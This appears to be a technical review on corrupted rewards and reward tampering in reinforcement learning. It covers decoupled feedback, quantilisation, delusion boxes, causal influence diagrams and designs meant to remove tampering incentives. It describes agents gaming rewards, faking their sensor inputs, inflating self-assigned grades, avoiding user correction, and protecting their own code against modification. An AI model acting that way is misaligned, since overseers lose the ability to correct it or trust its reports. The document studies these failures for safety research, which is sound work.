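This claim is about the worst case, so evidence can still be useful. A robot with sensible beliefs will do well in most of the houses it thinks likely. The proof places the corruption in the states the robot will visit. That would be an unfair test if corrupt states were scattered at random, but agents look for high observed reward, and corruption can produce it, as it did in the shower and the lagoon.

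### Asking about a room from outside it

The robot in the ten rooms is stuck because it can learn the reward of room 10 only by standing in room 10. Everitt and colleagues call such states *self-observing*. In ordinary reinforcement learning every state is self-observing, so the agent gets no evidence from other states that a falsely high reward is wrong.

Their first remedy is *decoupled feedback*. In state *s*, the agent receives a reading of the reward in another state *s′*, chosen at random. The reading may be blank if *s′* is not observable from *s*. If *s* is corrupt, any reading the agent gets there may be false, whichever state it is about.

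The paper illustrates this with two rooms, each truly worth 0 or 1, and a robot that knows at most one of them is corrupt. The robot gets the same readings from both rooms: 0 for room 1 and 1 for room 2. If either reading were wrong, both rooms would have to be corrupt, so the robot can conclude that the readings are right. A robot with ordinary feedback gets only half of this information.

| Feedback | Readings in room 1 | Readings in room 2 | True rewards still possible |
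|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled | 0 for room 1, 1 for room 2 | 0 for room 1, 1 for room 2 | (0, 1) |
| Ordinary | 0 for room 1, blank for room 2 | Blank for room 1, 1 for room 2 | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |

With ordinary feedback, the robot can't rule out that room 2 is corrupt and both rooms are worth 0, or that room 1 is corrupt and both are worth 1. It can rule out only that room 1 is worth 1 and room 2 is worth 0, because both rooms would have to be corrupt.

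The robot was lucky that the two rooms agreed. If room 1 had given the readings (0, 1) and room 2 had given (1, 1), it would have known that one of them was corrupt but not which. A third room would break the tie, which leads to the general condition. The agent can learn the true reward of every state if each state meets at least one of these requirements:

- it is observable from at least one safe state, or
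- it is observable from more than 2*q* states.

A reading from a safe state is always right. With more than 2*q* readings, at most *q* are wrong, so more than *q* are right, and the right ones all agree. The majority therefore gives the true reward. Under these conditions, the regret per step of the agent that treats reward as evidence falls to zero in the long run.

The agent may need a very long time to learn. In the proof, it wanders at random until it has had a reading of every state from every other state, and a formula gives the number of steps this could take on average. For a five-by-five grid with five actions, the formula gives about 76 quadrillion steps. An agent that explored more sensibly would need far fewer, but the theorem doesn't specify how many.

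Everitt and colleagues checked which existing ways of teaching values could meet the condition. Ordinary reinforcement learning can meet it only if there is no corruption. An agent that learns from stories can hear about almost any situation from almost anywhere, so it has many readings to compare. In another method, a version of *semi-supervised* reinforcement learning, a human carefully evaluates situations from time to time. The human can do this while the robot is back in the laboratory, which counts as a safe state. A robot in the kitchen can ask someone whether standing in the shower is worthwhile.

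Inverse reinforcement learning, in which the agent infers the reward by watching what a human does, is a borderline case. Some researchers had argued that such an agent is immune to corrupt rewards, because it treats what it sees only as evidence and so gains nothing by corrupting it. The paper gives a counterexample with two rooms. In room 2, the robot always perceives the human as choosing room 2, whatever the human really does. When the robot lets the human steer, they leave room 2 half the time. One explanation is that the human prefers room 2 but only manages to stay there half the time. The other is that the human prefers room 1 but only manages to get there half the time, and the robot is misreading the human's choices. Both explanations predict the same observations in both rooms, so the robot can't tell which is true however long it watches. If it assumes that misreadings are rare,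 it picks the first explanation and settles in room 2, which is the wrong room if the second is true.

The agent can detect false readings only if the errors depend on where it is. That is plausible for a sensor that fails when wet, but much less so for a human supervisor with a blind spot, who will give the same wrong evaluation everywhere, or for a collection of stories that all share a prejudice. If every state gives the same false reading, the agent cannot tell this from a world where every reading is true, and a majority vote makes it confident in the error. Later work on decoupled approval applies the same idea to feedback about actions.

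### Will the agent use the extra data?

The theorem also assumes that an agent with enough information will draw the right conclusion. *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (Nik Khah, 2026) tested this on language models with a small game that includes the mirror worlds. One of two options pays a point, and a reporter announces the result of each choice. The reports are accurate for the first four rounds. After that, the payouts may swap, the reporter may start reversing every result, both may happen, or neither. Swapped payouts with an honest reporter produce the same reports as unchanged payouts with a lying one.

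Nik Khah then added one verified record, which showed the real result of one round and what the reporter had said about it. In this game, a reporter who lies once lies in every later round, so one record is enough to tell whether the reporter is lying. The models had to answer "honest" or "lying" with a single letter and no written reasoning.

Qwen2.5-72B caught the lying reporter every time, but it also called the honest reporter a liar 38 percent of the time when nothing had changed and 58 percent of the time when the payouts had moved. The 38 percent figure is more reliable because, in those cases, the model always answered correctly when the prompt stated the answer, so it could read the question. When the payouts had moved, it sometimes answered wrongly even then. Llama-3.1-70B showed the same lopsided pattern, wrongly accusing the honest reporter 26 and 48 percent of the time, although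 on a strict reading both figures fail one of the study's own checks.

Irrelevant details affected how often the models cleared an honest reporter. The Qwen models did worse when the record was about round 6 instead of round 5, and Llama did worse when "honest" had the later of the two letters in the list.

In a separate prompt, Nik Khah asked the models to choose between two new options based on a report from the same reporter. On histories where the Qwen models had correctly said that the reporter was reversing every result, they still followed the report more than 80 percent of the time. The models date from 2024 and had no room to reason, so these results are weak evidence of what a current model would do with time to think. They do show that giving an agent the data doesn't ensure that it will act on it.

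### Choosing at random from the better options

When there is no second source of feedback, an agent could plan for the worst reward function that the evidence still allows, instead of for the expected reward. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proposes this for learning from uninformative feedback. In the ten rooms, this approach doesn't pick out a room, because any of them might be worth only 0.1, but it does suggest not relying entirely on one room.

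The second remedy of Everitt and colleagues avoids this through quantilisation, which means choosing at random among the better options. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) introduced the idea in a paper on limited optimisation, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced. She started from the problem that an agent told only to make money on the stock market might cause a crash in the process. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilisation to picking from a heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. A random apple is very likely fine, even if nobody can vouch for any particular one, but searching the heap for the most extreme apple offers no such protection.

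In the CRMDP version, the agent first explores until it has visited every state. It then picks one at random from the states whose observed reward is at least a threshold δ, goes there and stays.

The guarantee takes a few lines. Suppose there are *N* states, at most *q* of them are corrupt, and at least a share 1 − δ of all states have an observed reward of δ or more. The agent then has at least (1 − δ)*N* states to pick from. The chance that it picks a corrupt one is at most *q*/((1 − δ)*N*). Even if corrupt states are worth nothing, its expected true reward per step is at least

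δ × (1 − *q*/((1 − δ)*N*)).

A high threshold means that the honest states in the draw are good ones, but it also leaves fewer of them to dilute the corrupt ones. The best compromise is δ = 1 − √(*q*/*N*). Since no policy can earn more than 1 per step, the regret is then at most

1 − (1 − √(*q*/*N*))².

If 0.1 percent of states are corrupt, the threshold is about 0.97 and the regret is at most about 0.06 per step. The two agents in the previous theorem could have a regret close to 1 under the same conditions. But the limit on regret rises quickly as corruption spreads, to 0.19 if 1 percent of states are corrupt and 0.53 if 10 percent are.

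In the ten-room example, a robot that picks at random from rooms 6 to 10 earns an average of 0.62 per step in the world where the other robot did badly, because only one of those five rooms has a low true reward. Its regret is 0.38, compared with 0.9 for the other robot.

Acting at random can help because corrupt states tend to be the ones a maximising agent would seek out. An agent that doesn't always choose the state with the highest observed reward is less likely to end up in one. This wouldn't help if the corrupt states were scattered at random.

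The agent has to randomise over the states it ends up in rather than the actions it takes. Suppose a hundred doors lead to the shower and one leads to the kitchen, where the true reward is nearly as high as the shower's false one. Many ordinary learning algorithms sometimes choose an action at random, but a random door here nearly always leads to the shower. A quantiliser picks a random room instead, so it ends up in the kitchen half the time.

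In most tasks, an agent can't collect its reward by staying in one state. For these tasks, Everitt and colleagues define a general version that chooses among whole policies and requires different candidates to earn their rewards in different states. Otherwise, many of the candidates might get their reward from the same corrupt state. They say this version is for theoretical purposes only, since the agent would have to evaluate every policy. Its guarantee also becomes weak if the agent spends much of its time travelling between rewards.

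### What happened on the grid

Everitt and colleagues tested the simple version on a grid of 25 tiles. One tile was corrupt, with an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. One, two or four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9, and empty tiles were worth 0.1. They compared quantilisers with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates how much reward each action leads to, and with a *softmax* version that favours actions with higher estimates but doesn't always choose the highest. Each agent had 100 runs of a million steps. The table gives the average true reward at the end.

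| Agent | One goal | Two goals | Four goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

Q-learning found the corrupt tile and stayed on it, with an observed reward of 0.92 but a true reward of about 0.01. With four goals, the quantilisers had about the same observed reward as Q-learning but a true reward roughly 80 times as high.

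With one goal, however, the formula's threshold did worst. The formula gives 0.8 for one corrupt state in 25, and that threshold led to a true reward of 0.05. This is partly because the guarantee didn't apply. It assumes that at least a fifth of the tiles have a reward of 0.8 or more, and here only the goal and the corrupt tile appeared to.

That can't be the whole explanation, because every threshold in the table lies between the reward of an empty tile (0.1) and that of a goal (0.9). All three quantilisers should therefore have been drawing from the same tiles. With one goal, each should have picked the goal half the time and averaged 0.45. The average should have been 0.6 with two goals and 0.72 with four, which is close to what happened. So with one goal the simulated agents didn't behave like the agent in the theorem, and they were further off at higher thresholds. The conference version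 doesn't show this, because Everitt and colleagues printed only the four-goal results there and referred readers to the longer report for the rest.

Results also vary widely between runs because each depends on a single draw. With four goals and a threshold of 0.8, the standard deviation across runs was 0.32. A quantiliser that picks a goal does very well, but one that picks the corrupt tile stays there. The guarantee covers only the average, so it doesn't rule out a bad result in any particular run.

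### Is quantilisation worth the cost?

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested the idea with human demonstrations. The quantiliser ranks the demonstrations by the written reward and imitates a top fraction of them, such as the best tenth. With the best tenth, it can take any action at most ten times as often as the demonstrators did. If the written reward leaves out some kind of harm, and the demonstrators caused a little of it on average, the quantiliser will cause at most ten times as much on average.

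This works only if whatever the designers left out of the written reward is never very beneficial. Suppose the demonstrators' actions had large hidden benefits and large hidden harms that roughly cancelled out. The tenth of actions that score best on the written reward might keep the harms and lose the benefits, with no limit on how bad the result could be. Carey showed that, in this case, only imitating all the demonstrations has a guarantee. In the forum post *when to use quantilization*, Carey judged this the more realistic assumption for a fully general and autonomous task, and left open whether a quantiliser would suit any important task.

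The experiments used modified versions of three standard games. In one, a hopping robot was rewarded for leaning forward, and the agent that maximised this reward leaned until it fell over. Quantilisers beat the maximising agent in all three games. The strictest quantiliser, which imitated the top 1 percent of demonstrations, also clearly beat plain imitation in the hopping robot game, but quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. One of those was a pinball game, the only game in which the guarantee applied. The abstract's claim that quantilisation "outperforms baselines" is therefore too strong.

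*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a DeepMind survey of safety methods, is sceptical for a different reason. Limiting optimisation makes an agent worse at everything it does, including the great majority of things that were never a problem, so the survey describes the method as unlikely to be worthwhile. That seems right for an agent valued for finding unusual solutions, but less obviously so where many ordinary solutions are nearly as good as the best. Everitt and colleagues speculate that a quantiliser in the boat race could have chosen from a large range of winning routes by giving up only about 20 percent of the score.

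A similar idea has been applied to language models. A common way to improve a model's answers is to generate many, score each with a learned reward model and keep the one with the highest score. The more answers there are, the more likely it is that the highest score is due to an error by the reward model. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) analyses a randomised version of this choice. If the reward model's errors follow a bell curve, the part of the chosen answer's score that comes from errors grows without limit under the usual method as the number of answers increases, but levels off under the randomised one. However, the randomised method is never guaranteed to choose an answer that the reward model scores higher than an ordinary one.

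### Spotting corruption by its shape

A quantiliser avoids corrupt states by chance, without identifying them. *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) identifies them by making a stronger assumption, that the true reward changes gradually between neighbouring states while corruption makes the observed reward jump. If every spot in the bathroom has a true reward of about 0.2 but the observed reward in the shower is 1, the shower stands out. The paper shows that a CRMDP is solvable if its corruption is "spiky" enough in this sense. Its algorithm flags the corrupt states, and an ordinary learning algorithm can then work around them. In two simple gridworlds, this method learned the best policy.

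This gets around the problem with self-observing states without any new source of feedback, because the neighbours' rewards now count as evidence. But the assumption can easily fail, either because the true reward changes sharply between neighbours or because the corrupt reward doesn't. On the grid that Everitt and colleagues used, the real goals were worth 0.9 and the empty tiles around them 0.1, so the true reward jumped almost as sharply as the corrupt one. A detector strict enough to catch the false tile might well discard the goals too. And a wide area of corrupt states with similar readings has no jump except at its edge. A designer also has to define which states count as neighbours, which is simple on a grid but much harder for, say, a program that writes software.

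### What the model leaves out

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge several gaps in their work. They consider only a finite number of states, and their agents need to visit all of them. A warehouse robot will never see every arrangement of its parcels, so it would have to generalize from those it has seen, which the theorems don't cover.

The corruption function is also fixed. A state that gives an accurate reading today will give one tomorrow, whatever the agent does. This assumption fits the shower well enough. It fits the warehouse robot poorly, because once the robot puts a screen in front of the scoring camera, the scores are false wherever it goes. The model can cover this case if we make the screen part of the state, so that every arrangement of the warehouse has two versions, one with the screen up and one with it down. But then half of all states are corrupt. The limit on a quantiliser's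 regret rises to 0.91, which is too high to guarantee much. A majority vote would not help either, because it would need more observers than there are states. A reading from a safe state would still work, such as a report from someone who walks the aisles and counts the parcels.

The last gap is that a CRMDP assumes the agent always knows its true state, even though the reward it observes may be false. The model therefore doesn't cover the case where a stranger swaps the aisle signs, yet its remedies depend on nobody doing so. A majority vote among rooms works because the robot knows which room each reading came from. If the robot mistook one corrupt room for three, it would count that room's vote three times.

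## When has an agent tampered with its inputs?

A corruption function shows which rewards are false, but not how they became false. To decide whether the warehouse robot tampered with its camera, an investigator has to trace what the robot's action changed, what the camera recorded and how the scoring rule turned that recording into points. The formal study of this problem began with a thought experiment about an agent that controls everything it perceives.

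### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau divide an agent's world into an inner environment and a *delusion box*. Every observation from the inner environment passes through the box before it reaches the agent. At each step, the agent chooses an action for the inner environment and a program for the box. The program can replace the real observation with any other. The box leaves observations unchanged until the agent reprograms it.

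Ring and Orseau consider four agents that maximise different things:

- A reinforcement-learning agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation. It programs the box to replace that reward with 1.
- A goal-seeking agent succeeds when its observations match a goal. It programs the box to produce the shortest series of observations that does so.
- A prediction-seeking agent scores by predicting its next observation. It programs the box to produce an easily predictable sequence.
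- A knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many theories of its environment as possible. Observations that it wrote itself tell it nothing about the inner environment, so it does not use the box consistently.

The reinforcement-learning agent doesn't need to be sure that the box exists. Let *p* be the probability that it does, and let *r̄* be the average reward the agent would get by ignoring an existing box. Trying to use the box earns at least *p* per step on average, because the reward is 1 if the box exists and at least 0 if it doesn't. Ignoring the box earns at most *p* × *r̄* + (1 − *p*), because no reward exceeds 1. Using the box is therefore better once

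*p* > 1/(2 − *r̄*).

An agent that averages 0.5 without the box will use it once *p* exceeds two-thirds. For an agent that averages 0.9, the threshold is about 91 percent. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) points out that Ring and Orseau's arguments, which they present as "arguments" rather than theorems, are not complete proofs.

The box allows two kinds of interference. The reinforcement-learning agent overwrites a reward that the environment has already produced. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) models this with a "self-delusion function", which turns the original reward into the one the agent observes. The goal-seeking agent falsifies the observations that determine whether it has reached its goal. Protecting the reward on its way to the agent would stop only the first kind of interference.

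### Reading a causal influence diagram

A causal influence diagram shows this difference. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a graph with three types of node and arrows that never form a loop. Squares represent the agent's decisions, diamonds its rewards and circles everything else. An arrow into a decision shows what the agent observes before it decides, and any other arrow means that one thing can directly affect another.

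Three paths from the warehouse robot's action might look like this:

- action → parcels on shelves → camera image → points
- action → screen in front of camera → camera image → points
- action → wear on the robot's wheels

An agent can gain reward by influencing something only if that thing lies on a path from a decision to a reward. The screen lies on such a path, but the wear on the wheels doesn't, because in this diagram it has no effect on the points. Daylight also affects the camera image, but no arrow leads from the robot's action to daylight, so the robot can't use it to gain points.

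*Agent Incentives* calls this kind of reason to influence something an *instrumental control incentive*. Let *U* be the total reward, *X* the thing the agent might influence and *d* a possible decision. The agent has this incentive in a given situation if, for every optimal policy,

E[*U* with *X* as it would be under *d*] ≠ E[*U*],

where E is the expected value given what the agent has observed. To apply this to the screen, imagine that the robot goes on sorting parcels but the screen goes up as if the robot had put it there. If the expected points change, the screen matters as a means to points. Adding wear to the wheels in the same way would change nothing.

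The paper proves that an agent cannot have this incentive if the diagram contains no path through *X* from the decision to the reward. If there is such a path, the incentive exists in some model with that diagram, but not necessarily in the one at hand. For example, a scoring rule might receive the camera image but give the same number of points whatever it shows. A diagram can therefore rule out an incentive to tamper, but it can't establish that one exists or how strong it is. Ruling one out also requires the designers to know the causes. If they forget that the robot can reach the camera, they will leave out an arrow and wrongly conclude that the camera is safe.

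In the diagram, no arrow runs directly from the parcels to the points. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) explains this restriction with an AI that answers questions about the weather. Its developers have measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind but not of sunshine, so they can't make its reward depend directly on whether the sun shone. Sunshine is *latent* for them, meaning they can only infer it from its effects. For the warehouse's scoring rule, a parcel's position is latent and the camera image is observable, so the robot can gain points by changing the image without moving any parcels.

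### Tampering with the rule or its inputs

In *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, Everitt and Hutter (2018) used causal graphs to study wireheading and delusion boxes. They grouped the problems by whether the reward came from a fixed program, a human, or a function learned from a human. Everitt and colleagues replaced that report with a 2021 paper on reward tampering, which instead distinguishes interference with the scoring rule from interference with its inputs.

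Designers assume that their scoring rule matches the intended one, or eventually will, as long as certain conditions hold. For example, they may assume that the agent leaves alone the program that computes the score. An agent tampers with the rule if it influences the rule by making one of these conditions fail. Tampering includes changing the program or its output, as well as *feedback tampering*, in which the agent interferes with the information people provide to train or correct the rule.

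Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a grid containing rocks and diamonds, which the agent can push by walking into them. The designers want diamonds in a goal area and no rocks. The reward at each step is

*R* = *θ*_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + *θ*_rock × (rocks in the goal area).

The initial values of *θ*_diamond and *θ*_rock are wrong and reward the agent for collecting rocks instead of diamonds. If the agent visits a tile that represents the user, the user changes *θ*_diamond to +1 and *θ*_rock to −1. The agent can also step on two other tiles to switch either value between −1 and +1. The designers assume that it will neither avoid the user nor touch those two tiles. However, an optimal reinforcement-learning agent sets both values to +1 and collects both rocks and diamonds. Stepping on the two tiles changes the reward rule directly, while avoiding the user to prevent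 a correction would be feedback tampering.

Input tampering leaves the rule alone. To describe it, Everitt and colleagues write the observation at time *t* as

*O_t* = *O*(*S_t*; *Θ_t*),

where *S_t* contains the facts relevant to the task and *Θ_t* describes how those facts produce the observation. Some variation in *Θ_t* is normal, as when a robot turns its head and its camera shows a different part of the room. The agent tampers with its inputs if it pushes this relation outside the range the designers intended.

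The definition refers to task-relevant facts because a camera pointed at a fake picture may be working perfectly. It still shows whatever is in front of it, so the relation between the image and the full state of the warehouse has not changed, but the image no longer depends on which parcels are on the shelves. Everitt and colleagues give a loose test in a footnote, which is to imagine changing a relevant fact a moment earlier and consider how the input would change. Removing a parcel would change the image from an unobstructed camera, but not the image from a camera with a recording playing in front of it.

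### Fake diamonds on the lens

In another version of the rocks-and-diamonds grid, the agent sees only the four tiles above and to its right. The scoring rule receives the same observation and bases the reward on how many diamonds appear in the goal area. In the intended solution, the agent steps up and then right, which pushes the diamond into the goal area.

The agent can instead visit a tile that adds a fake diamond to one of the four tiles in its view. The fakes move with the agent, so Everitt and colleagues compare them to small pictures taped to the camera lens. Four visits fill the view with diamonds, and a fifth removes them all. The agent gets the highest observed reward by filling its view and then walking to the goal area. If all four visible tiles lie within that area, the rule counts four diamonds even if no real diamonds are there.

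Two paths lead to the reward:

- action → real diamond's position → observation → reward
- action → pictures on the lens → observation → reward

The designers want the agent to use the first path, but both paths end with the arrow from the observation to the reward. Cutting that arrow would remove the agent's incentive to collect real diamonds as well as its incentive to fake them, so a design that removes only the incentive to tamper has to change something else.

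Africa and Ting give conditions under which tampering is always the better choice. Suppose the agent can tamper at any time, tampering guarantees the maximum reward of 1, and honest actions yield at most 0.8 on average. An agent that acts honestly then gives up at least 0.2 on average at that step. It can't make up the loss later, because tampering would earn the maximum at every later step anyway. Tampering is therefore better however much the agent values future rewards. In the grid, though, tampering takes several moves to set up, so an agent that gave very little weight to later rewards might prefer the two honest moves.

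*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) found that this kind of foresight mattered in a similar grid. The agent was supposed to push one of two boxes into a hole, after which a camera would detect the box and end the episode. The agent received 1 point per box and lost 0.01 points per step. Agents that optimised over a long enough horizon used a box to block the camera and then pushed both boxes into the hole. The points were accurate because each box did go in, but the missing camera signal affected the rule for ending the episode, which also helps determine the total reward.

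### Where the definition is uncertain

An ordinary MDP doesn't specify which changes the designers intended. If its states include the pictures on the lens, they are objects the agent can add, and some states with pictures have high rewards. An agent that tapes up four fake diamonds has therefore solved the problem correctly. Everitt and colleagues make this point about tampering with the rule, which we can detect only if someone has identified part of the environment as the rule and stated what the agent should leave alone. The same applies to inputs, because the definition needs an intended range.

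Africa and Ting try to identify tampering without referring to intentions. They call an action "task-focused" if it affects observations only by changing the state, and treat any other influence on observations as manipulation. This works for their language model that grades itself, because the model directly chooses the grade that the reward depends on. It works less well for the warehouse robot. Putting up a screen counts as task-focused if the modeller includes the screen in the state, but as manipulation if the modeller treats it as part of the observation process.

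Another approach is to measure the interference. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) uses a simulated 3D world where the distance between two blocks stores the agent's reward. It measures corruption by comparing the value written to the blocks with the value later read from them. The agent's real task was to collect apples, but an agent trained on the stored reward ignored them and carried the blocks away. Another agent, which maximised advice about the value of each individual action, mostly collected apples but picked up a block when it was close enough to gain immediately from doing so.

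This measure does not show why a block moved, since an agent with nothing to gain can knock into one while exploring at random. Kumar and colleagues say they have no principled way to distinguish active tampering from failing to preserve the conditions that the feedback needs. They recommend measuring both corruption and task performance and comparing them with a baseline agent's.

Africa and Ting's experiment with self-graded summaries shows why a baseline matters. When the model's grade was its reward, the grade exceeded measured accuracy by about 0.92 on average. When the model still graded itself but an outside measure determined its reward, the gap was 0.55, so a large part of the inflation occurred even when a higher grade did not increase the reward.

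Some sensors also fail because of how the agent moves. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* simulates a running robot whose speed sensor reads too high when the front of its body drops close to the ground. In a different simulation, a legged robot receives a false bonus when it hits the ground hard while moving fast. An agent trained with that bonus performed worse on the real task than one trained without it. Both robots' movements change how the reading relates to actual performance, though neither robot has altered the sensor. Whether this is tampering depends on whether those movements fall outside the range the designers intended, which they may never have specified.

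An input can also be accurate about one thing and misleading about another. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) describes small programs in which a robber may remove a diamond from a vault. Each program checks the hardness and shine of the vault's contents and prints a description of them. In one example, the robber takes the diamond but leaves a rock of the same hardness. The hardness reading is correct for the rock but misleading as evidence that the diamond is still there. Under Everitt and colleagues' footnote test, the relation between the reading and the diamond has failed, because removing the diamond no longer changes the reading.

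The same test can identify tampering when the reading happens to be true. Suppose the warehouse robot plays a recording of full shelves while the shelves are actually full. The image is accurate, but it would look the same if someone removed the parcels. Roger and colleagues' validation data excludes comparable cases, in which the diamond is present but at least one measurement would have been positive without it. A definition based only on whether the input is false would miss these cases until someone moved a parcel or stole the diamond.

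Roger and colleagues nevertheless call measurement tampering "a specific type of specification gaming", and Everitt and colleagues call input tampering "a specific variety of gaming". These labels make sense if gaming means any way of earning reward without doing the task, because a better rule might have detected the false input and withheld the reward. They do not fit the narrower meaning this report uses.

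Kumar and colleagues instead distinguish gaming, in which the feedback is wrong as supplied, from tampering, in which the agent can corrupt accurate feedback. Input tampering falls between the two. A scoring rule given a recording supplies the wrong number of points, even if those points then reach the robot unchanged. Their mathematical model lets agents corrupt only the output of the feedback process and assumes accurate inputs, but their simulated world also lets agents corrupt what the feedback provider receives. Encrypting the channel between the rule and the robot would protect the output, but the rule could still receive a recording.

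### When the agent uses the same sensor

An agent may have a reason to keep its inputs accurate if it also needs them to choose its actions. In a causal influence diagram, a shared observation has two routes to reward:

- observation → reward
- observation → agent's next action → later reward

The first route can favour a false observation. The second generally favours an informative one, because the agent can act better if it knows what is happening.

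Suppose the warehouse robot also uses the scoring camera to find its way. If it plays a recording to the camera, it earns 10 points an hour but can't find its charger, so it stops after three hours with 30 points. If it sorts parcels instead, it earns 5 points an hour for an eight-hour shift, or 40 points in total, so it does better by keeping the camera clear. If the robot has a separate navigation camera, however, it can play the recording, still find the charger, and earn 80 points over the same shift.

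Separate sensors limit what a stranger can falsify at once, but they also let the robot falsify its score without impairing its own view. In the diagram, the scoring camera now affects reward only through the first route, so the robot no longer needs that camera to be accurate. It still has a reason to keep its navigation camera accurate.

Sharing a sensor gives only limited protection, because the agent may be able to falsify the part of an observation that determines its reward and leave the rest intact. For example, Ring and Orseau's reinforcement-learning agent changes its reward to 1 but still receives accurate information about the world. Their goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations, so they no longer observe the real environment.

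Losing all accurate observations matters only if the agent could use them to gain something or avoid a loss. Ring and Orseau explore this by letting the environment modify the agent's code, which could stop the agent from using the delusion box. Under certain conditions, the optimal reinforcement-learning agent then behaves as if its only purpose were to keep its code unchanged, and it uses accurate information to avoid threats while the box supplies its reward. The goal-seeking agent faces a conflict because it needs accurate observations to detect danger, but using the box would falsify them. It might first find a safe state, for instance by hiding or eliminating threats, before using the box.

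## Can an agent be built that gains nothing by tampering?

Designers can try to make tampering harder, for instance by putting the scoring camera in a cage or encrypting the points sent to the robot. Everitt and colleagues expect a sufficiently capable agent to find ways around most such defences. They look instead for designs in which the agent gains nothing by tampering, so a more capable agent has no more reason to tamper. In a causal influence diagram, such a design removes every unintended path to reward through the scoring rule or its inputs, but keeps a path through the task.

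### Judging the future by today's rule

An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent adds up the points it expects to receive, and each point comes from whatever rule is in force at the time. If the robot rewrites its rule to pay a million points for idling, those points count in its plans. Jürgen Schmidhuber met this problem while designing programs that could rewrite any part of their own code. His solution was to have the agent judge its whole predicted future by the rule it has now. If *Θ_t* is the rule at time *t*, *S_t* the state and *k* the present step, the agent stops maximising the sum of *R*(*S_t*; *Θ_t*) over future steps and maximises the sum of

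*R*(*S_t*; *Θ_k*).

Everitt and colleagues call this current-reward-function optimisation. A robot whose current rule counts parcels on shelves gains nothing by switching to the million-point rule, because it would then idle all night, and idling scores zero under the current rule.

The rule may still change, and the agent will then act on the new one. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, it might push rocks into the goal area for a while, meet the user, and then push them out again to make room for diamonds. How the agent responds to this possibility depends on whether its plans take such changes into account.

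Suppose they do. The agent predicts that a corrected rule would lead it to collect diamonds, which are worth −1 under its present rule. This creates a path from its action to the later rule, then to its later actions, and then to states that the present rule scores. The agent therefore protects its present rule. In the grid, it stays off the two tiles that change the rule, but it also walks around the user and keeps collecting rocks. The design removes the incentive to inflate the reward but creates an incentive to avoid correction, which is feedback tampering.

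Suppose the agent plans as if it will choose all its later actions by its current rule, even though it won't. No later action in its plan depends on the later rule, so the path disappears. This agent neither avoids the user nor steps on the tiles. In the grid, the user stands directly below the agent's starting position, so the agent walks into the user on its way, receives the correct rule and collects diamonds.

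That success depended partly on the layout. An agent with no reason to avoid a correction also has no reason to seek one, so if the user stood in a far corner, the agent could go on collecting rocks. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) deals with this by rewarding each action by the value it would have if the agent rejected any update to its goal, plus a small constant bonus if the agent accepts updates. As long as the agent can reject updates without losing reward, it gains nothing by giving up reward to prevent them, and the bonus makes accepting them the better choice.

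Both of Everitt and colleagues' planning agents need the rule to be *private*, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other agents could read the rule, the planning agent might rewrite it to convince them that it would cooperate. The rule must also score states of the world and give no points for the content of the later rule. The agent that plans for changes to the rule also needs the rule to carry no information about how the world works. Otherwise, it might alter the rule just to learn from the user's reaction.

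Designers who worry most about accidental damage to a good rule might prefer the agent that protects it, while those who expect to correct the rule should prefer the agent that ignores changes. They may also make this choice without noticing when they pick a learning algorithm. Everitt and colleagues suggest that Q-learning may naturally ignore changes to the rule, while some versions of SARSA, a similar algorithm that learns from the actions the agent actually takes next, may plan for them.

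### A version for neural networks

These agents are idealised planners. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* builds a practical method on the same idea by treating each new experience as a possible change to what the agent values. When an observed reward differs enough from the agent's prediction, the method trains two copies of the agent's networks, one with the new experience and one without it. It then scores the two resulting policies using the agent's current reward estimates, and keeps the experience only if learning from it doesn't lower the score.

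In the paper's version of rocks and diamonds, a switch changes the observed reward for a rock from −1 to +10. An ordinary learner exploits the switch. The new method rejected the experiences that led to this exploit. Across four grids and three simulated robot tasks, with ten runs each, it performed about as well as an agent trained on the true reward.

Much of this success came from the data the agent started with. The method needs some experience free of hacking, and for the grids the researchers collected it in copies with the switch or other loophole removed. Without this preparation, the method did no better than an ordinary learner in a test on one grid, but 300 steps of preparation were enough for every run to succeed. In five of the seven tasks, freezing the reward estimates after preparation, without checking new experiences, also matched the agent trained on the true reward. The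 check mattered where the frozen estimates contained errors.

A badly prepared agent can also entrench its mistakes, like the agent that protects its rule for collecting rocks. The method would not stop the boat from circling in the lagoon either. If the agent has already learned to value the targets, it will see a policy that hits more of them as an improvement.

### Learning the rule without biasing the answer

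An agent that could plan for corrections without resisting them would be better still. One way to build one is to make its learning process *uninfluenceable*, so that the agent's actions don't change the rule it can expect to learn.

In *direct learning*, the agent's objective is the rule the user intends, which the agent can neither see nor change. Feedback from the user is only evidence about that rule. In the diagram, every path from the feedback to the reward passes through the agent's own later actions, so the feedback can help the agent only by giving it information. If the feedback is private, contains no information about the world except the intended rule and doesn't itself enter the reward, the agent's only incentive is to make the feedback more informative. In the grid, the agent goes to the user as soon as possible, learns that diamonds are good and collects them. If there were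 also a source of advice that the agent knew was unreliable, the agent would disregard it.

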